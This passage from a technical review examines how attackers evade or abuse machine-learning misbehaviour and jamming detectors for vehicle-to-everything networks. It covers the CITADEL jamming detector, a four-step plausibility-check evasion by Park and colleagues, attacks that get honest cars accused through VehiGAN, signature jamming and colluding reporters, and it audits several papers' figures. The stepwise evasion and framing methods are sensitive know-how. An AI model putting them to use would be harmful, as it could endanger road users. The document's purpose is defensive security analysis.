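- **Distance.** This measures how far the classifier's internal description of the window lies from the centre of the nearest known class, allowing for the normal spread.

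The system scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and takes the plain average. It flags the window if the average passes a threshold, or if the reconstruction signal alone is extreme.

CITADEL detected all known types of jamming and nearly all windows from 15 attacks it had not trained on. Reconstruction alone detected 94.1% of the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 57.8% for the other two signals together. If every measurement produces a new window, the system would wrongly flag about 58 windows an hour at its false positive rate of 0.4%, though many of these would overlap and merge into single alarms.

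### Attacks on CITADEL

CITADEL's developers limited the perturbations to what they considered physically possible. They capped the change to each subcarrier and required the changes to vary smoothly over time and across neighbouring subcarriers. The loosest cap was 1 decibel in strength and 10° in phase.

In the white-box test, projected gradient descent with 100 steps made the classifier label 2.3% of sweeping-jamming windows as normal at the largest budget. The anomaly signals caught about three-quarters of those, so 0.57% of all sweeping-jamming windows escaped detection. None escaped at half that budget or less. For the transfer test, the developers built attacks on four sets of substitute models. The best of these evaded CITADEL 0.37% of the time on average.

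In the query test, the attacker repeatedly tries perturbations and watches the detector's response. Square Attack evaded detection in 4.4% of windows with sweeping jamming and 11.7% of windows with an unfamiliar burst pattern. CITADEL misses about 5% of the burst windows even without any perturbation. The attack needed up to 5,000 tries per window, which at eight seconds each would take 11 hours of live jamming. It also needs the detector's numerical score, and a method that used only the presence or absence of an alarm never succeeded.

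The query attack's result casts doubt on the white-box result. An attacker with full knowledge can also run Square Attack, so the true white-box evasion rate for sweeping jamming must be at least 4.4%, not 0.57%. The gradient attack evidently missed perturbations that evade detection. The developers attribute this to the two stages' gradients pointing in opposing directions, but the average cosine similarity they measured between the gradients was 0.007, which means the directions are almost unrelated. An attacker can move in two unrelated directions at once, although each gets a smaller share of the perturbation budget.

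An attacker who has already fooled the classifier needs to suppress only one of the three signals, as long as reconstruction stays below its separate limit. CITADEL's developers argue that equal weights force an attacker to suppress all three. But for a window that the classifier labels normal, the calibrated threshold for the average is about 0.75. With one signal at zero and the other two at their maximum, the average is only 0.67. Making the classifier confident in its wrong answer lowers the energy signal anyway, so the limit on reconstruction probably caught most of the misclassified windows.

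### The comparison with JamShield

The developers also used Magmaw, a published system that learns to generate perturbations for wireless models, to compare CITADEL with eight other methods. The table shows the four built for jamming detection, with evasion rates at half the largest budget. HussainEdge and JamShield classify known attacks, while BloodHound+ and JADE look for reconstruction errors. (JADE was designed for mobile networks and is unrelated to the vehicular detector JaDe.)

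| Detector | Known attacks detected | Unfamiliar attacks detected | False positive rate | Evasion with Magmaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITADEL | 100.0% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| JamShield | 99.1% | 44.8% | 0.1% | 92.3% |
| HussainEdge | 99.9% | 55.9% | 5.8% | 48.4% |
| JADE | 64.0% | 82.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| BloodHound+ | 35.9% | 26.4% | 12.4% | 67.6% |

JamShield looked like the best alternative until it was attacked, but the version tested was not the one that Panitsas and colleagues built. CITADEL's developers reimplemented every method on subcarrier measurements and gave JamShield the same type of neural network as CITADEL's own classifier. The original used 20 measurements from several layers of the network, because Panitsas and colleagues thought that signal strength and noise gave too limited a picture. It might have been harder to evade, since a perturbation that disguises the subcarriers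 doesn't restore lost packets. The 92.3% is good evidence that a single classifier working on subcarrier measurements is fragile, but it doesn't measure how easy the original JamShield is to evade.

CITADEL's 4.2% evasion rate is an average over four types of jamming. Evasion was below 0.5% for constant, pulsed and random jamming but 16.3% for sweeping jamming, so an attacker would choose sweeping. At the largest budget, sweeping jamming evaded the whole system 57.9% of the time.

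Nearly all of this evasion happens at the first stage, which fails to forward the jammed windows to the second. The CITADEL paper doesn't count this as a security failure, arguing that jamming strong enough to harm the link must disturb the subcarriers, and that the second stage will detect it once it has the window. But the second stage never receives these windows, so in use the jammer goes unnoticed. Whether the jamming would do any harm depends on how many packets still get through, which none of the evaluation's six measures covers.

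A car could avoid the problem by sending every window to the second stage. The first stage is meant to reduce the second stage's workload, and removing it hardly changed detection in CITADEL's own tests. The full analysis takes 14 milliseconds on a small graphics processor, which is practical in a vehicle. Magmaw's evasion rate against the second stage alone averaged 0.2% at half the largest budget. At the largest budget, it stayed below 5% for known types of jamming but reached 18.5% for one unfamiliar type. But false alarms might increase, because the developers tuned the second stage on windows that the first had already selected.

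### What would change in a moving car

CITADEL's developers tested only digital attacks, in which they altered recorded measurements and transmitted no perturbations. They expect attacks from a real transmitter to be less effective because of timing errors and noise. That is plausible for an attacker who calculates a perturbation for each window, but less certain for one who prepares a waveform in advance, given what happened with the drone detectors.

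The fixed nodes are a more serious limitation. In the laboratory, most of the first stage's false alarms came from movement in the room, which changed the subcarriers in ways that resembled weak jamming. On a road, the vehicles carrying the radios move too. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres between two messages sent a tenth of a second apart, or about 59 wavelengths at 5.9 GHz, so the radio path may have changed completely. A detector would need to learn a much wider range of normal behaviour, which would make jamming easier to hide. The limit on how quickly a perturbation may change would also need revising, since abrupt changes between messages would be normal.

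At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 240 metres during an eight-second window. V2X messages arrive more often than the laboratory measurements did, so collecting 32 messages from one neighbour would take 3.2 seconds, or 96 metres. Pooling messages from many neighbours would be faster but would mix different radio paths.

CITADEL's developers also warn that bursts shorter than a tenth of a second may not disturb a window enough to raise an alarm. The selective sidelink jammer transmits for about a millisecond at a time. Its effect on the measurements would be even smaller, because a receiver normally takes them only from messages whose control field it can decode. The jammer destroys that field in the target's messages, so those messages would normally provide no measurements, and the measurements from every other car remain clean.

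## How can a sender of false messages avoid detection?

An insider who sends false messages has an easier task than a jammer in one respect. A jammer's perturbation must still work after travelling the radio path, but the insider writes most of the monitor's input directly and can transmit any value that fits in a message field. To do harm, though, the false values have to change what the receiving car does. Small changes to the true values are easy to hide but rarely have that effect, and large ones tend to break a rule or look abnormal to the model.

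### The attacker's optimisation problem

The sender has to choose changes that mislead the receiver as much as possible without raising an alarm:

maximise H(x + δ), subject to gᵢ(x + δ) ≤ θᵢ for every rule i, and s(x + δ) < τ

Here x is a sequence of messages and δ is the set of changes to them. H measures the harm, such as the seconds the changes add to the receiver's estimate of the time to collision. Each gᵢ is a quantity that a plausibility check calculates, such as acceleration, and θᵢ is the maximum the check allows. The learned monitor's anomaly score is s, and its alarm threshold is τ.

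The rules mostly follow from physics, so an attacker can guess them and check each message against them before sending it. To calculate s, the attacker needs the model or a substitute for it. Without either, the attacker can only keep the changes small and hope that they look normal.

A sender of false messages can avoid detection more easily by spreading a change over several messages. Suppose a car driving at a steady speed overstates its speed by 0.2 m/s. If it adds all of this in one message, a receiver that gets ten messages a second calculates an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 20 m/s³. A typical rule might allow a jerk of only 15 m/s³. If the car instead raises its reported speed by 0.05 m/s in each of four messages, the acceleration is 0.5 m/s² and the jerk is 5 m/s³. The reported speed ends up the same, but each step is small enough to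 pass for sensor noise.

Gradual changes also work against monitors that predict the next value from earlier ones, because each false value feeds into the next prediction. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) demonstrated a gradual attack in simulation, on a car's internal network rather than on V2X. The attacker intercepts one measurement, the car's distance from the centre of its lane, predicts the next honest value from recordings of normal driving, and adds an error that grows slowly to a fixed size. The car's position filter treats the error as real movement, and the steering corrects for it, which took the car as much as 1.25 metres off course and out of its lane. Five learned detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time during the attack, compared with 66–100% for cruder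 attacks. The simulated vehicle weighed only 380 kg and drove at 20 km/h. A V2X message could have a similar effect only where the receiver feeds it directly into control, as cooperative adaptive cruise control does.

*Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) describes an attack that sends false data over the links between vehicles. The detector is a fixed formula, not a learned model, and adds up how far the cars depart from their planned spacing. The attack leads the platoon onto a course the attacker has chosen while keeping the spacing correct, so the total settles back to zero. The formula also gives false alarms while a platoon is settling into formation, which would be a good time to start such an attack.

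### The attack by Park, Park and Jeon

The most detailed evasion test on safety messages is in *Adversarial Attacks on Plausibility Checks in V2X Security* (Park, Park and Jeon, December 2025). The attacker is an insider who wants to hide an imminent collision. The receiver verifies each message's signature, applies plausibility checks, and passes the surviving messages to a learned monitor. The checks limit speed to 40 m/s, acceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk to 15 m/s³. They also allow lateral acceleration to differ from speed times yaw rate by up to 5 m/s².

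The attack has four steps:

1. Wait until the time-to-collision falls below three seconds, since constant tampering would be easier to notice.
2. Change the reported speed by a small amount, at most 0.15 m/s, spread over four messages. Reduce the change if it causes too much jerk.
3. Recalculate the acceleration and yaw rate to match the new speed.
4. Run the plausibility checks on the result, and use it only if it passes.

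The researchers took 100,000 messages from VeReMi simulations, covering 19 kinds of attack, and interpolated them to ten messages per second. They trained three models on messages that had passed the checks and tested them on a separate scenario. In that scenario, they applied their changes to 3,250 attack messages, and 99.8% still passed the checks.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
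|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76% | 73% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Small neural network | 7% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Sequence model (LSTM) | 98.7% | 42.2% | 0.999 | 0.83 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats rules and learned detectors together. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests.

The last step of the attack discards any change that fails the checks, which almost guarantees the 99.8% figure. The checks were already a poor filter, passing 21% of both honest and attack messages. A car that relied on them would discard about four in five honest messages and be no better protected. Nearly all failures of the basic range checks came from the jerk limit. The researchers attribute this to the simulator, and interpolating messages that were originally a second apart may have made it worse.

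Before the attack, the random forest and the small neural network performed at about chance level, and only the sequence model did better. The forest's AUROC of 0.51 and recall of 76% mean that it flagged most messages, whether honest or not. The small drops in the forest's and the neural network's performance under attack therefore don't show whether the attack helps a sender evade detection.

The detector's fall in recall to 42.2% is large but hard to interpret. The altered messages were already attacks in VeReMi, such as false speeds and ghost vehicles, so the test measured whether small changes hide those attacks. The changes were also chosen without any information about the model, although evading it is one of the stated goals. A detector that loses more than half its recall to such changes is very fragile, and it may have been relying on an accidental regularity in the simulated data.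 The forest had statistics covering the same one-second window and found nothing, which strengthens that suspicion. Adding random noise of the same size would have shown whether the design of the attack mattered.

The paper's F1 scores raise a further doubt. Together with recall, they imply that after the attack the sequence model's precision fell from about 97% to 45%, and its false alarms rose from about 3 to 52 for every 100 attack messages. The attack does not change honest messages, so false alarms should not have increased. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the choice of test messages or how they were grouped into windows.

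### The time-to-collision figures

Park and colleagues also report that the attack raised the mean time-to-collision from 2.79 to 9.80 seconds and concealed every hazardous event. The average change in speed was about 0.08 m/s. The definition is simple:

time-to-collision = gap / closing speed

Take a car that is 28 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, which gives 2.8 seconds. If the car in front claims to be 0.08 m/s faster than it is, the closing speed appears to be 9.92 m/s and the result is 2.82 seconds. For the same lie to turn 2.8 seconds into 9.8, the closing speed c must satisfy

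2.8 × c = 9.8 × (c − 0.08)

which gives c = 0.11 m/s and a gap of about 0.3 metres. The cars would be almost touching and barely moving relative to each other. Even with the largest permitted change, 0.15 m/s, the closing speed would be 0.21 m/s and the gap 0.6 metres.

The calculation caps the time at 10 seconds and also assigns that value when the cars are not closing. After the attack, the lower quartile was exactly 10 seconds, so at least three-quarters of the values were at the cap. A change of 0.15 m/s can put them there only if the cars were hardly closing before the attack.

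The original values are also odd, because they go up to 5.00 when the attack is supposed to start below three seconds. They have a mean of 2.79, a standard deviation of 1.30 and quartiles of 1.66 and 3.90. Random numbers spread evenly between 0.5 and 5 would have a mean of 2.75, a standard deviation of 1.30 and quartiles of 1.63 and 3.88. Traffic would be unlikely to match that pattern so closely. The published code and logs should show where the values came from. Until someone explains the values, the seven-second increase is not evidence of danger on the road.

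The problem may affect the recall result too. Time-to-collision is one of the 60 features the researchers computed for their detectors. If the sequence model received it, an artificial jump of seven seconds could explain part of the lost recall.

Hiding this collision would require a much larger lie. To make a time to collision of 2.8 seconds look like 9.8 at a gap of 28 metres, the car in front would have to overstate its speed by about 7 m/s. If the overstatement grew by 0.05 m/s per message, this would take 14 seconds. An attack that waits for the three-second trigger has time for only 30 messages, or 1.5 m/s, so the attacker would have to start well before the danger arose. It would also have to falsify its position to match, because comparing its reported speed with the distance travelled would otherwise expose the lie.

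### Other evasion studies

The result of Park and colleagues is doubtful, but other work supports the general claim that high benchmark scores don't imply resistance to evasion. Shah (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Learning-Based V2X Misbehavior Detection Systems*, tested four detector designs on VeReMi and its Extension, ranging from a classifier that compares two consecutive messages to a neural network that reconstructs whole sequences. Shah altered messages while keeping them consistent in space, time and motion. Detectors that had been nearly perfect in ordinary tests still missed substantial numbers of these messages. The number missed depended on the type of false position and the attack method.

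The project's proposal, Shah's *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of ML-Based Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* (2026), describes two ways to avoid detection. One moves a false message towards the average of normal messages, which requires data but no access to the detector. The other, HopSkipJump, queries the detector repeatedly and uses only its yes-or-no outputs to find a small change that makes it miss the false message. An attacker would probably need a car with the same detector to collect those outputs.

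*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much such knowledge helps an attacker, based on attacks against monitors of a car's internal data bus. Attacks using full knowledge of the monitor reduced its performance by up to 60%, and attacks built on a substitute, trained on separate but similar data, reduced it by up to 43%. Some of the substitute attacks made the monitor detect more, so an insider who can't test against the real model risks making detection more likely with every perturbation.

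An attacker can also invent a believable journey without adversarial calculations. In an attack called SixPack v2, a car reports emergency braking while driving on at normal speed. It then gradually moves its claimed position back to its real one, imitating a car that recovers and rejoins the traffic. *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco et al., 2026) simulated 27 such attackers among 536 vehicles in Luxembourg. It tested F2MD, a widely used framework of plausibility and consistency checks, in the configuration that worked best against this attack. F2MD's median precision was only slightly above 0.4 when a tenth of the vehicles acted as detectors and about 0.23 when all of them did, so more than half of its alarms were wrong in every case.

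### Retraining and distillation

Adversarial training is the obvious way to strengthen the model itself. Park and colleagues recommend it, and Sedar and Kalalas plan to try it on their detector, but the measured successes come from networks inside the vehicle. Longari and colleagues describe an LSTM monitor for in-vehicle Ethernet whose recall fell to 2% under gradient attacks and returned to about 98% after retraining on attacked examples. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) describes a detector retrained in rounds, with new attacked examples added each time and difficult ones favoured. The detector reached 99–99.5% accuracy against four attack methods, but it had trained on the same four.

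For safety messages, the training examples should also obey the physical constraints, or the model will learn to resist changes that the plausibility checks would already catch. But if a false journey is one that an honest car might well have driven, training the model to flag it will also make it flag honest cars. *Adapt or Get Schooled* (Viti, 2026) examines this conflict between robustness and ordinary detection on in-vehicle networks.

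Combining several models doesn't reliably make evasion harder. Shah found that bagging, which trains many copies of a classifier on different samples of the data and combines their predictions, did not consistently improve robustness. A hybrid of a sequence network and a support vector machine reduced evasion by gradient attacks only for some types of false position. In *VEHIGAN*, Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues report that one-step evasion failed against their detector, but they did not test iterated evasion.

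Defensive distillation tries to deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. A classifier turns its internal scores z into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, called the temperature, is normally 1. If the scores for "attack" and "normal" are 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 55% and 45% at T = 20. The designer trains a first model at a high temperature, then trains a second on the first one's softened probabilities at the same temperature. In use, the second model runs at T = 1. Its scores have grown large to suit the high temperature, so its probabilities are now very close to 0 or 1 and hardly respond to small changes in the input. A simple gradient attack finds almost no direction to follow.

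An attacker who knows about this defence can easily get round it, because it hides the direction that leads across the model's decision boundary without moving the boundary very far. Dividing the scores by 20 again, or calculating the gradient from the scores instead of the probabilities, restores the missing direction. The attacker can also avoid the problem by building the attack on an undistilled substitute model.

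Habeeb, Khaleel and Abdulnabi (2024), in *Enhancing Security and Performance in Vehicular Adhoc Networks*, report high accuracy for some classifiers after distillation, but their data describe jammed radio links, not false messages. Only 68 of their 390 measurements came from jamming. Those were taken in traffic at 25–35 mph and the normal ones in traffic at 70–80 mph, so a classifier might partly have learned to tell fast traffic from slow. They also used the single-step gradient attack, which distillation is best at blocking. Their results therefore don't show that distillation would protect a message monitor from an attacker who expects it.

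### Longer windows

The natural response to an attacker who spreads a lie over many messages is to examine more messages at once. A 14-second ramp spans seven of the two-second windows that message monitors often use, and the change within each may look harmless. In *GCP*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in systems where cars share what their sensors detect. Their attack gets past defences that look for outliers in a single round of messages, and their countermeasure also checks whether messages are consistent over time.

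A longer window works well against false messages whose inconsistencies build up slowly. If a sender overstates its speed by 0.08 m/s but reports its true position, the discrepancy is only 8 centimetres after one second, but 2.4 metres after 30. However, an honest car with worn tyres can give a speed reading that is 1% too high, which at 20 m/s adds up to 6 metres in the same 30 seconds. If the sender changes its reported position to match its false speed, no discrepancy builds up, however long the window.

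A monitor's memory of earlier steps can make it easier to evade. When Sedar and Kalalas inserted false values into gaps in the data, they evaded their LSTM-based agent far more often than XGBoost, although both had the same windows. They think the agent was vulnerable because it depended on earlier steps, while XGBoost treated each window separately. With 1% of values missing at random, the reported evasion rate against the agent was 72%, but the agent's F1 score of 0.83 is possible only if it still flagged at least 71% of attack messages. The evasion rate must therefore cover only a subset of those messages, probably the ones the attacker had altered. Sedar and Kalalas applied no plausibility checks, which might have caught some of the inserted values.

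### Comparing messages with radar and cameras

All the defences described so far look for signs of a lie within the messages. A sensor can show directly that a message is false, even if the messages are consistent with each other. A car's radar measures the gap and closing speed to the vehicle ahead, so the lie of 7 m/s needed to hide the collision would be obvious. A lie of 0.08 m/s might be too small for radar to detect, but it would also be nearly harmless.

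Sensors can't check messages about vehicles they can't see, which are the vehicles for which V2X is most valuable. An attacker can report a non-existent braking car behind a lorry or round a bend, where radar can neither confirm nor refute it. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues first tried to detect the SixPack attack with vehicles' own sensors and found the results promising, but blocked views and narrow fields of view limited the method.

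They therefore moved the check to cameras at traffic lights, which have a fixed, higher viewpoint. For each message from within 100 metres, the system looks for a real vehicle within 2 metres of the claimed position and raises an alarm if there is none. In 100 simulations at each level of coverage, it never flagged an honest vehicle. With cameras at all 43 signalled junctions, its median F1 was 0.94. Recall was lower with cameras at fewer junctions or with a range of only 25 metres.

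A sender avoids detection as long as its claimed position stays within the system's tolerance of 2 metres from its true one. A car that falsely claims to brake at 6 m/s² while holding a steady speed is 2 metres from its claimed position after about 0.8 seconds, by which time it has sent eight false messages at the American rate. A car that reports its true position with a false speed never triggers the alarm, because the system compares only positions. A tighter tolerance would catch smaller lies but cause false alarms. Even 2 metres may be too strict between tall buildings, where Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues note that satellite positions can be wrong by up to 5 metres. Cameras are also expensive to install and maintain, and a road authority may find them hard to justify away from busy junctions.

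## How can an attacker make the monitor accuse honest vehicles?

To make the monitor accuse an honest car, an attacker only needs a message that the monitor flags, even if the message is harmless. The attacker therefore doesn't have to balance harm against stealth, as a sender of false messages does. *Adversarial attacks in intrusion detection systems* (Aloraini and Javed, 2024) treats triggering false alarms in connected vehicles as an attack goal in its own right. CITADEL's developers left such attacks out of their tests.

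If false alarms are common enough, people stop trusting the system. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a United States risk assessment of V2X warnings, which found that the main risk was drivers switching V2X off after too many false warnings, since the system fails if too few cars take part. The assessment covered warnings caused by false messages, but a monitor that keeps reporting non-existent attackers could lose people's trust in the same way.

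An attacker can also target one honest car. A receiver that distrusts the car ignores its warnings, and if the misbehaviour authority revokes the car's certificates, every other receiver ignores its warnings too.

### From an alarm to revocation

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) specifies how a European car reports misbehaviour, although the European certificate policy doesn't yet set requirements for such reports. ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications. A report takes this route:

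1. The receiving car's monitor flags a message. Each manufacturer decides which alarms deserve a report.
2. The car puts together the suspicious messages in their original signed form and names the checks that they failed. For some checks it may also have to include what its map or sensors showed.
3. It signs the report with one of its own short-lived certificates, encrypts it, and uploads it when it next has a connection, perhaps at home or in a garage.
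4. The authority analyses the reports it has received and decides whether to act.

An attacker can't easily fabricate evidence against an honest car, because a report must contain the original messages and the attacker can't forge another car's signature. For example, it can't invent a message in which that car claims to be driving at 600 km/h. But if a reporter states that its radar detected nothing at the car's claimed position, the authority has no evidence beyond that statement. An insider can also cast suspicion on an honest car by claiming to be in the same place. The two cars' signed messages then show that at least one position is wrong, but not which one.

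A reporter could also leave out messages that would explain the suspicious one. An example policy from ETSI would make this harder by requiring a report to include five messages from before the suspicious one and five from after it.

In the American design, the authority starts an investigation when reports accumulate. It first has to find out whether they concern the same car, since cars keep changing certificates. Each certificate contains a linkage value,

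lv = plv₁ ⊕ plv₂

where plv₁ and plv₂ come from two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit. During an investigation, one of these organisations can tell the misbehaviour authority whether two certificates belong to the same car, without revealing which car it is. To revoke the car, both organisations release a secret seed. From the two seeds, every receiver can calculate the linkage values of the car's current and future certificates and reject them. The seeds don't reveal earlier values, so the car's past journeys stay private.

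Brecht and colleagues note that their design has no way to undo a revocation. A car that loses its certificates must repeat the whole initial set-up, so a false accusation can affect it long after the attack ends.

### VehiGAN

One-step evasion failed against VehiGAN, the detector by Shahriar and colleagues, but the same method easily made its individual models flag honest cars. The detector uses generative adversarial networks, each of which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. A generator G turns random numbers z into fake message sequences. A discriminator D learns to give real sequences x higher scores than fake ones. Training solves

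min over G of [ max over D of ( E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))] ) ]

where E is the average. As the fakes improve, the discriminator has to learn finer details of real traffic. After training, the detector uses only the discriminator, and its anomaly score is s(x) = −D(x).

The training data were 1,018,098 honest messages from 475 simulated cars in Boston. Each input covers ten messages, with twelve numbers per message, such as changes in position and speed along two axes. Shahriar and colleagues trained 60 models and ranked them on data that included examples of attacks. VehiGAN keeps the best few and, for each decision, averages the scores of a random selection of them.

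VehiGAN reportedly did best on 20 of the 35 types of attack it was tested on. Most of these were ties, and to two decimal places it beat every simpler method on only seven. Its average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.93 for an autoencoder that used the same inputs. The main argument for VehiGAN is therefore its resistance to adversarial changes.

The adversarial tests used a threshold for each model that flagged less than 1% of honest inputs. The fast gradient sign method then altered honest inputs to raise their anomaly scores. The table shows average false positive rates for the ten best single models.

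| Size of change | Random noise | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| 1% | No increase | About 50% |
| 2% | Below 40% | Nearly 100% |

The noise column is worrying too. If random changes of 2% can make a model flag a substantial share of honest inputs, it could also flag an honest car whose sensors are slightly noisier than those in the simulation, even without an attacker.

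Shahriar and colleagues think evasion failed because the changes pushed false messages further outside the normal range. The changes may also have been too small, since a change of 2% can't disguise a car that claims to be hundreds of metres from its true position. Honest inputs are often close to the threshold, so a small change can still push them over it.

### Does a random ensemble help?

Combining models reduced the false alarms, an improvement that Shahriar and colleagues put at about 92%. When the attacker knew only the best model, the false positive rate was mostly below 5% with at least five candidate models and at least two in use. When the attacker knew all the candidates, the rate was still mostly below 5% with more than five candidates and at least five in use.

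An ensemble helps because a change that raises one model's score may lower another's. Suppose ten models are equally sensitive to every input, but in unrelated directions. A single step can then move their average score only about a quarter as far as it could move one model's score. An attacker could compensate with a change about four times as large, or use many small steps to find a better change. The ensemble tests included neither.

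Part of the improvement may come from a more lenient threshold. VehiGAN averages both the scores and the thresholds of the selected models, and averaging the scores evens out the models' individual errors. Honest inputs therefore probably exceed the combined threshold less than 1% of the time, but some attacks may also stay below it. The detection results are AUROC values, which don't show how many attacks the ensemble would miss at that threshold.

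Random selection is also more useful against evasion than against false alarms, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must succeed against every selection, while one who wants a false alarm may need to succeed only once. If each message had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a car sending ten messages a second would have a 99.4% chance of triggering at least one within ten seconds. The receiving car should therefore require several alarms before it reports a sender.

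Shahriar and colleagues published a longer version in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in 2025. Its threat model includes attackers who use adversarial changes to hide false data. The abstract repeats the figures of 20 out of 35 attacks and a 92% improvement, and mentions no iterated or otherwise stronger attack.

### Who could make these changes?

The researchers obtained the 50% and 100% rates by changing the twelve derived numbers directly. No sender can set those numbers independently, so the rates don't show how easily someone beside the road could frame a passing car. VehiGAN calculates its 120 inputs from about 60 relevant values in ten messages. For example, the velocity components are v·cos θ and v·sin θ, and the acceleration components are a·cos θ and a·sin θ, where θ is the heading, so a false heading changes all four at once. With real messages, a single step would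 probably cause fewer false alarms than in the test.

The 1% changes may also be larger than they sound. The paper plots an example input on a scale from roughly 0 to 1, so 1% probably means 1% of each input's range. For a velocity component between −30 and 30 m/s, that is 0.6 m/s, whereas a speed reading 1% too high for a car travelling at 20 m/s is off by only 0.2 m/s.

An outsider can't make even these changes to another car's messages, because the signature check would fail. An insider can change its own messages, but the monitor would then accuse the insider's own car. This might still suit an attacker who wants to discredit the monitor, because nearby cars would raise alarms about messages that were almost true. To frame another car, the attacker would have to tamper with that car's equipment or influence its messages from outside.

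A jammer can make the monitor accuse an honest vehicle by blocking some of its messages. One of VehiGAN's inputs is the change in position from one message to the next. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between messages, but if a jammer blocks one of them, the next change is 4 metres, as if the car were travelling at 40 m/s. A monitor can avoid this mistake by dividing each change by the time elapsed, or by being trained on data with many lost messages.

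### Discrediting a car by damaging its signatures

In *Targeted Discreditation Attack against Trust Management in Connected Vehicles*, Twardokus, Ponicki and colleagues used a jammer to damage a car's reputation. The jammer recognises the target by its current certificate and transmits for less than half a millisecond, corrupting only the message's signature. The receiver then gets a message that seems to come from the target but fails the signature check.

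They tested this over the air with V2Verifier, an open-source test system they had built. Three software radios using 802.11p acted as the target, the receiver and the jammer. The receiver gave the target a reputation score of 1,000 and took off one point for each failed signature. The score returned to 1,000 every five minutes, when the target changed its certificate. If the score reached zero, the target counted as misbehaving and due for revocation.

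The jammer damaged about 80% of the messages it aimed at. Attacking every message brought the score down to zero in about two minutes, and attacking one in five took up to five minutes.

These times depend heavily on the scoring rule and the quality of the link. Even without jamming, ordinary radio errors removed as much as half of the target's score in five minutes, or about 500 failed signatures in 3,000 messages. In the slower attack, the jammer could cause only about 480 failures in that time, so more than half of the lost points came from ordinary errors. The score also could not recover. If every valid signature had restored a point, the slower attack would have failed, but jamming every message would still have worked in about two and a half minutes.

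Damaged messages also probably wouldn't reach the signature check on a commercial radio. Each 802.11p message carries a 32-bit checksum, which misses random damage only about once in four billion times. A receiver that discards messages with bad checksums would lose the jammed ones before checking their signatures. The test receiver evidently processed messages with bad checksums, since ordinary errors alone produced hundreds of failed signatures. Twardokus and colleagues argue that security shouldn't depend on the checksum, because a skilled attacker could shape the damage to get past it. That would be much harder than the attack they demonstrated. They left tests with commercial equipment for later work.

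The evidence rules in ETSI's standard would also protect the target if the authority applied them strictly. A report has to show that the accused car sent the suspicious messages, and a message with a broken signature can't show that. A reputation score inside the receiving car may not have this safeguard. Reports from more receivers don't help, because the same burst can damage the message at several honest receivers, which then all report the failure.

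### Honest reports about a deceived car

Satellite spoofing produces stronger evidence against an innocent car because the car itself signs the false position. ETSI counts sending false information as misbehaviour even when it is unintentional, so the car is formally a misbehaving vehicle.

Brecht and colleagues describe how a revocation might begin. A malicious car reports a position 3 metres to the left of its true one, which triggers warnings in oncoming cars, and their reports lead to an investigation. A spoofer that shifted an honest car's satellite-derived position by 3 metres could start the same process. The victim's messages would carry valid signatures and other cars' radar would contradict the reported position, so more honest witnesses would strengthen the case against the victim. None of the studies described here tested the whole sequence from a spoofed signal to a revocation.

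If the spoofer stays in one place, the authority has a good chance of noticing that many cars misbehave there and behave normally elsewhere. A spoofer that follows one victim would be harder to recognise. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper on how authorities could respond to misbehaviour, suggests suspending a vehicle that misbehaves repeatedly at different places or times, and the victim of a travelling spoofer would fit that description. The paper also lists a faulty satellite receiver, which would need repair, as an accidental cause of misbehaviour, but a garage would find nothing wrong with the victim's receiver.

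Records from the car's own wheel-speed and inertial sensors could clear it, unless the position had drifted slowly.

### Colluding reporters

Insiders can also work together and lie about what they observed. *CATS* (2025) describes a scheme in which vehicles vote on each other's trustworthiness. A ban requires at least two downvotes in separate time windows, and each vehicle can cast only one downvote per period. A lone attacker therefore can't ban anyone, but two attackers working together can.

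*SAFE* (2026) describes stronger protection. The authority keeps only a reporter's latest verdict on each vehicle for a given event, so repeating an accusation has no extra effect. It also gives less weight to reporters with low trust scores. Limiting the number of vehicles in each report would also help. But honest witnesses still have to outnumber colluding ones, and if every witness is malicious, the authority needs another source, such as roadside sensors.

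Honest cars can be a minority around the victim even if they are a large majority nationally. About one European car in a hundred has V2X, so a victim with 100 other cars in range has, on average, one honest witness. If equipped cars are spread at random, two colluders would outnumber the honest witnesses about three times in four.

A single insider might be enough to get an honest vehicle accused if it can pose as twenty witnesses by signing reports with each of its valid certificates. ETSI requires that the authority be unable to link a reporter's short-lived certificates to its long-term identity, so another organisation would have to check whether several reports came from the same vehicle. A linkage authority could do this in the American design, though Brecht and colleagues describe the check for accused cars, not for reporters.

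Waiting longer before revoking a car also makes collusion harder. In *IPEK* (2026), the authority revokes a vehicle only if its trust score stays below a threshold for several rounds in a row. Suppose false reports push an honest car below the threshold in 10% of rounds. If the rounds are independent, the chance of five such rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000. They aren't independent if the same colluders or the same spoofer follows the victim. Waiting also leaves real attackers in the system longer. Revoking an honest vehicle makes the next false accusation easier, because the authority then discards that vehicle's honest reports.

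### Poisoned training data

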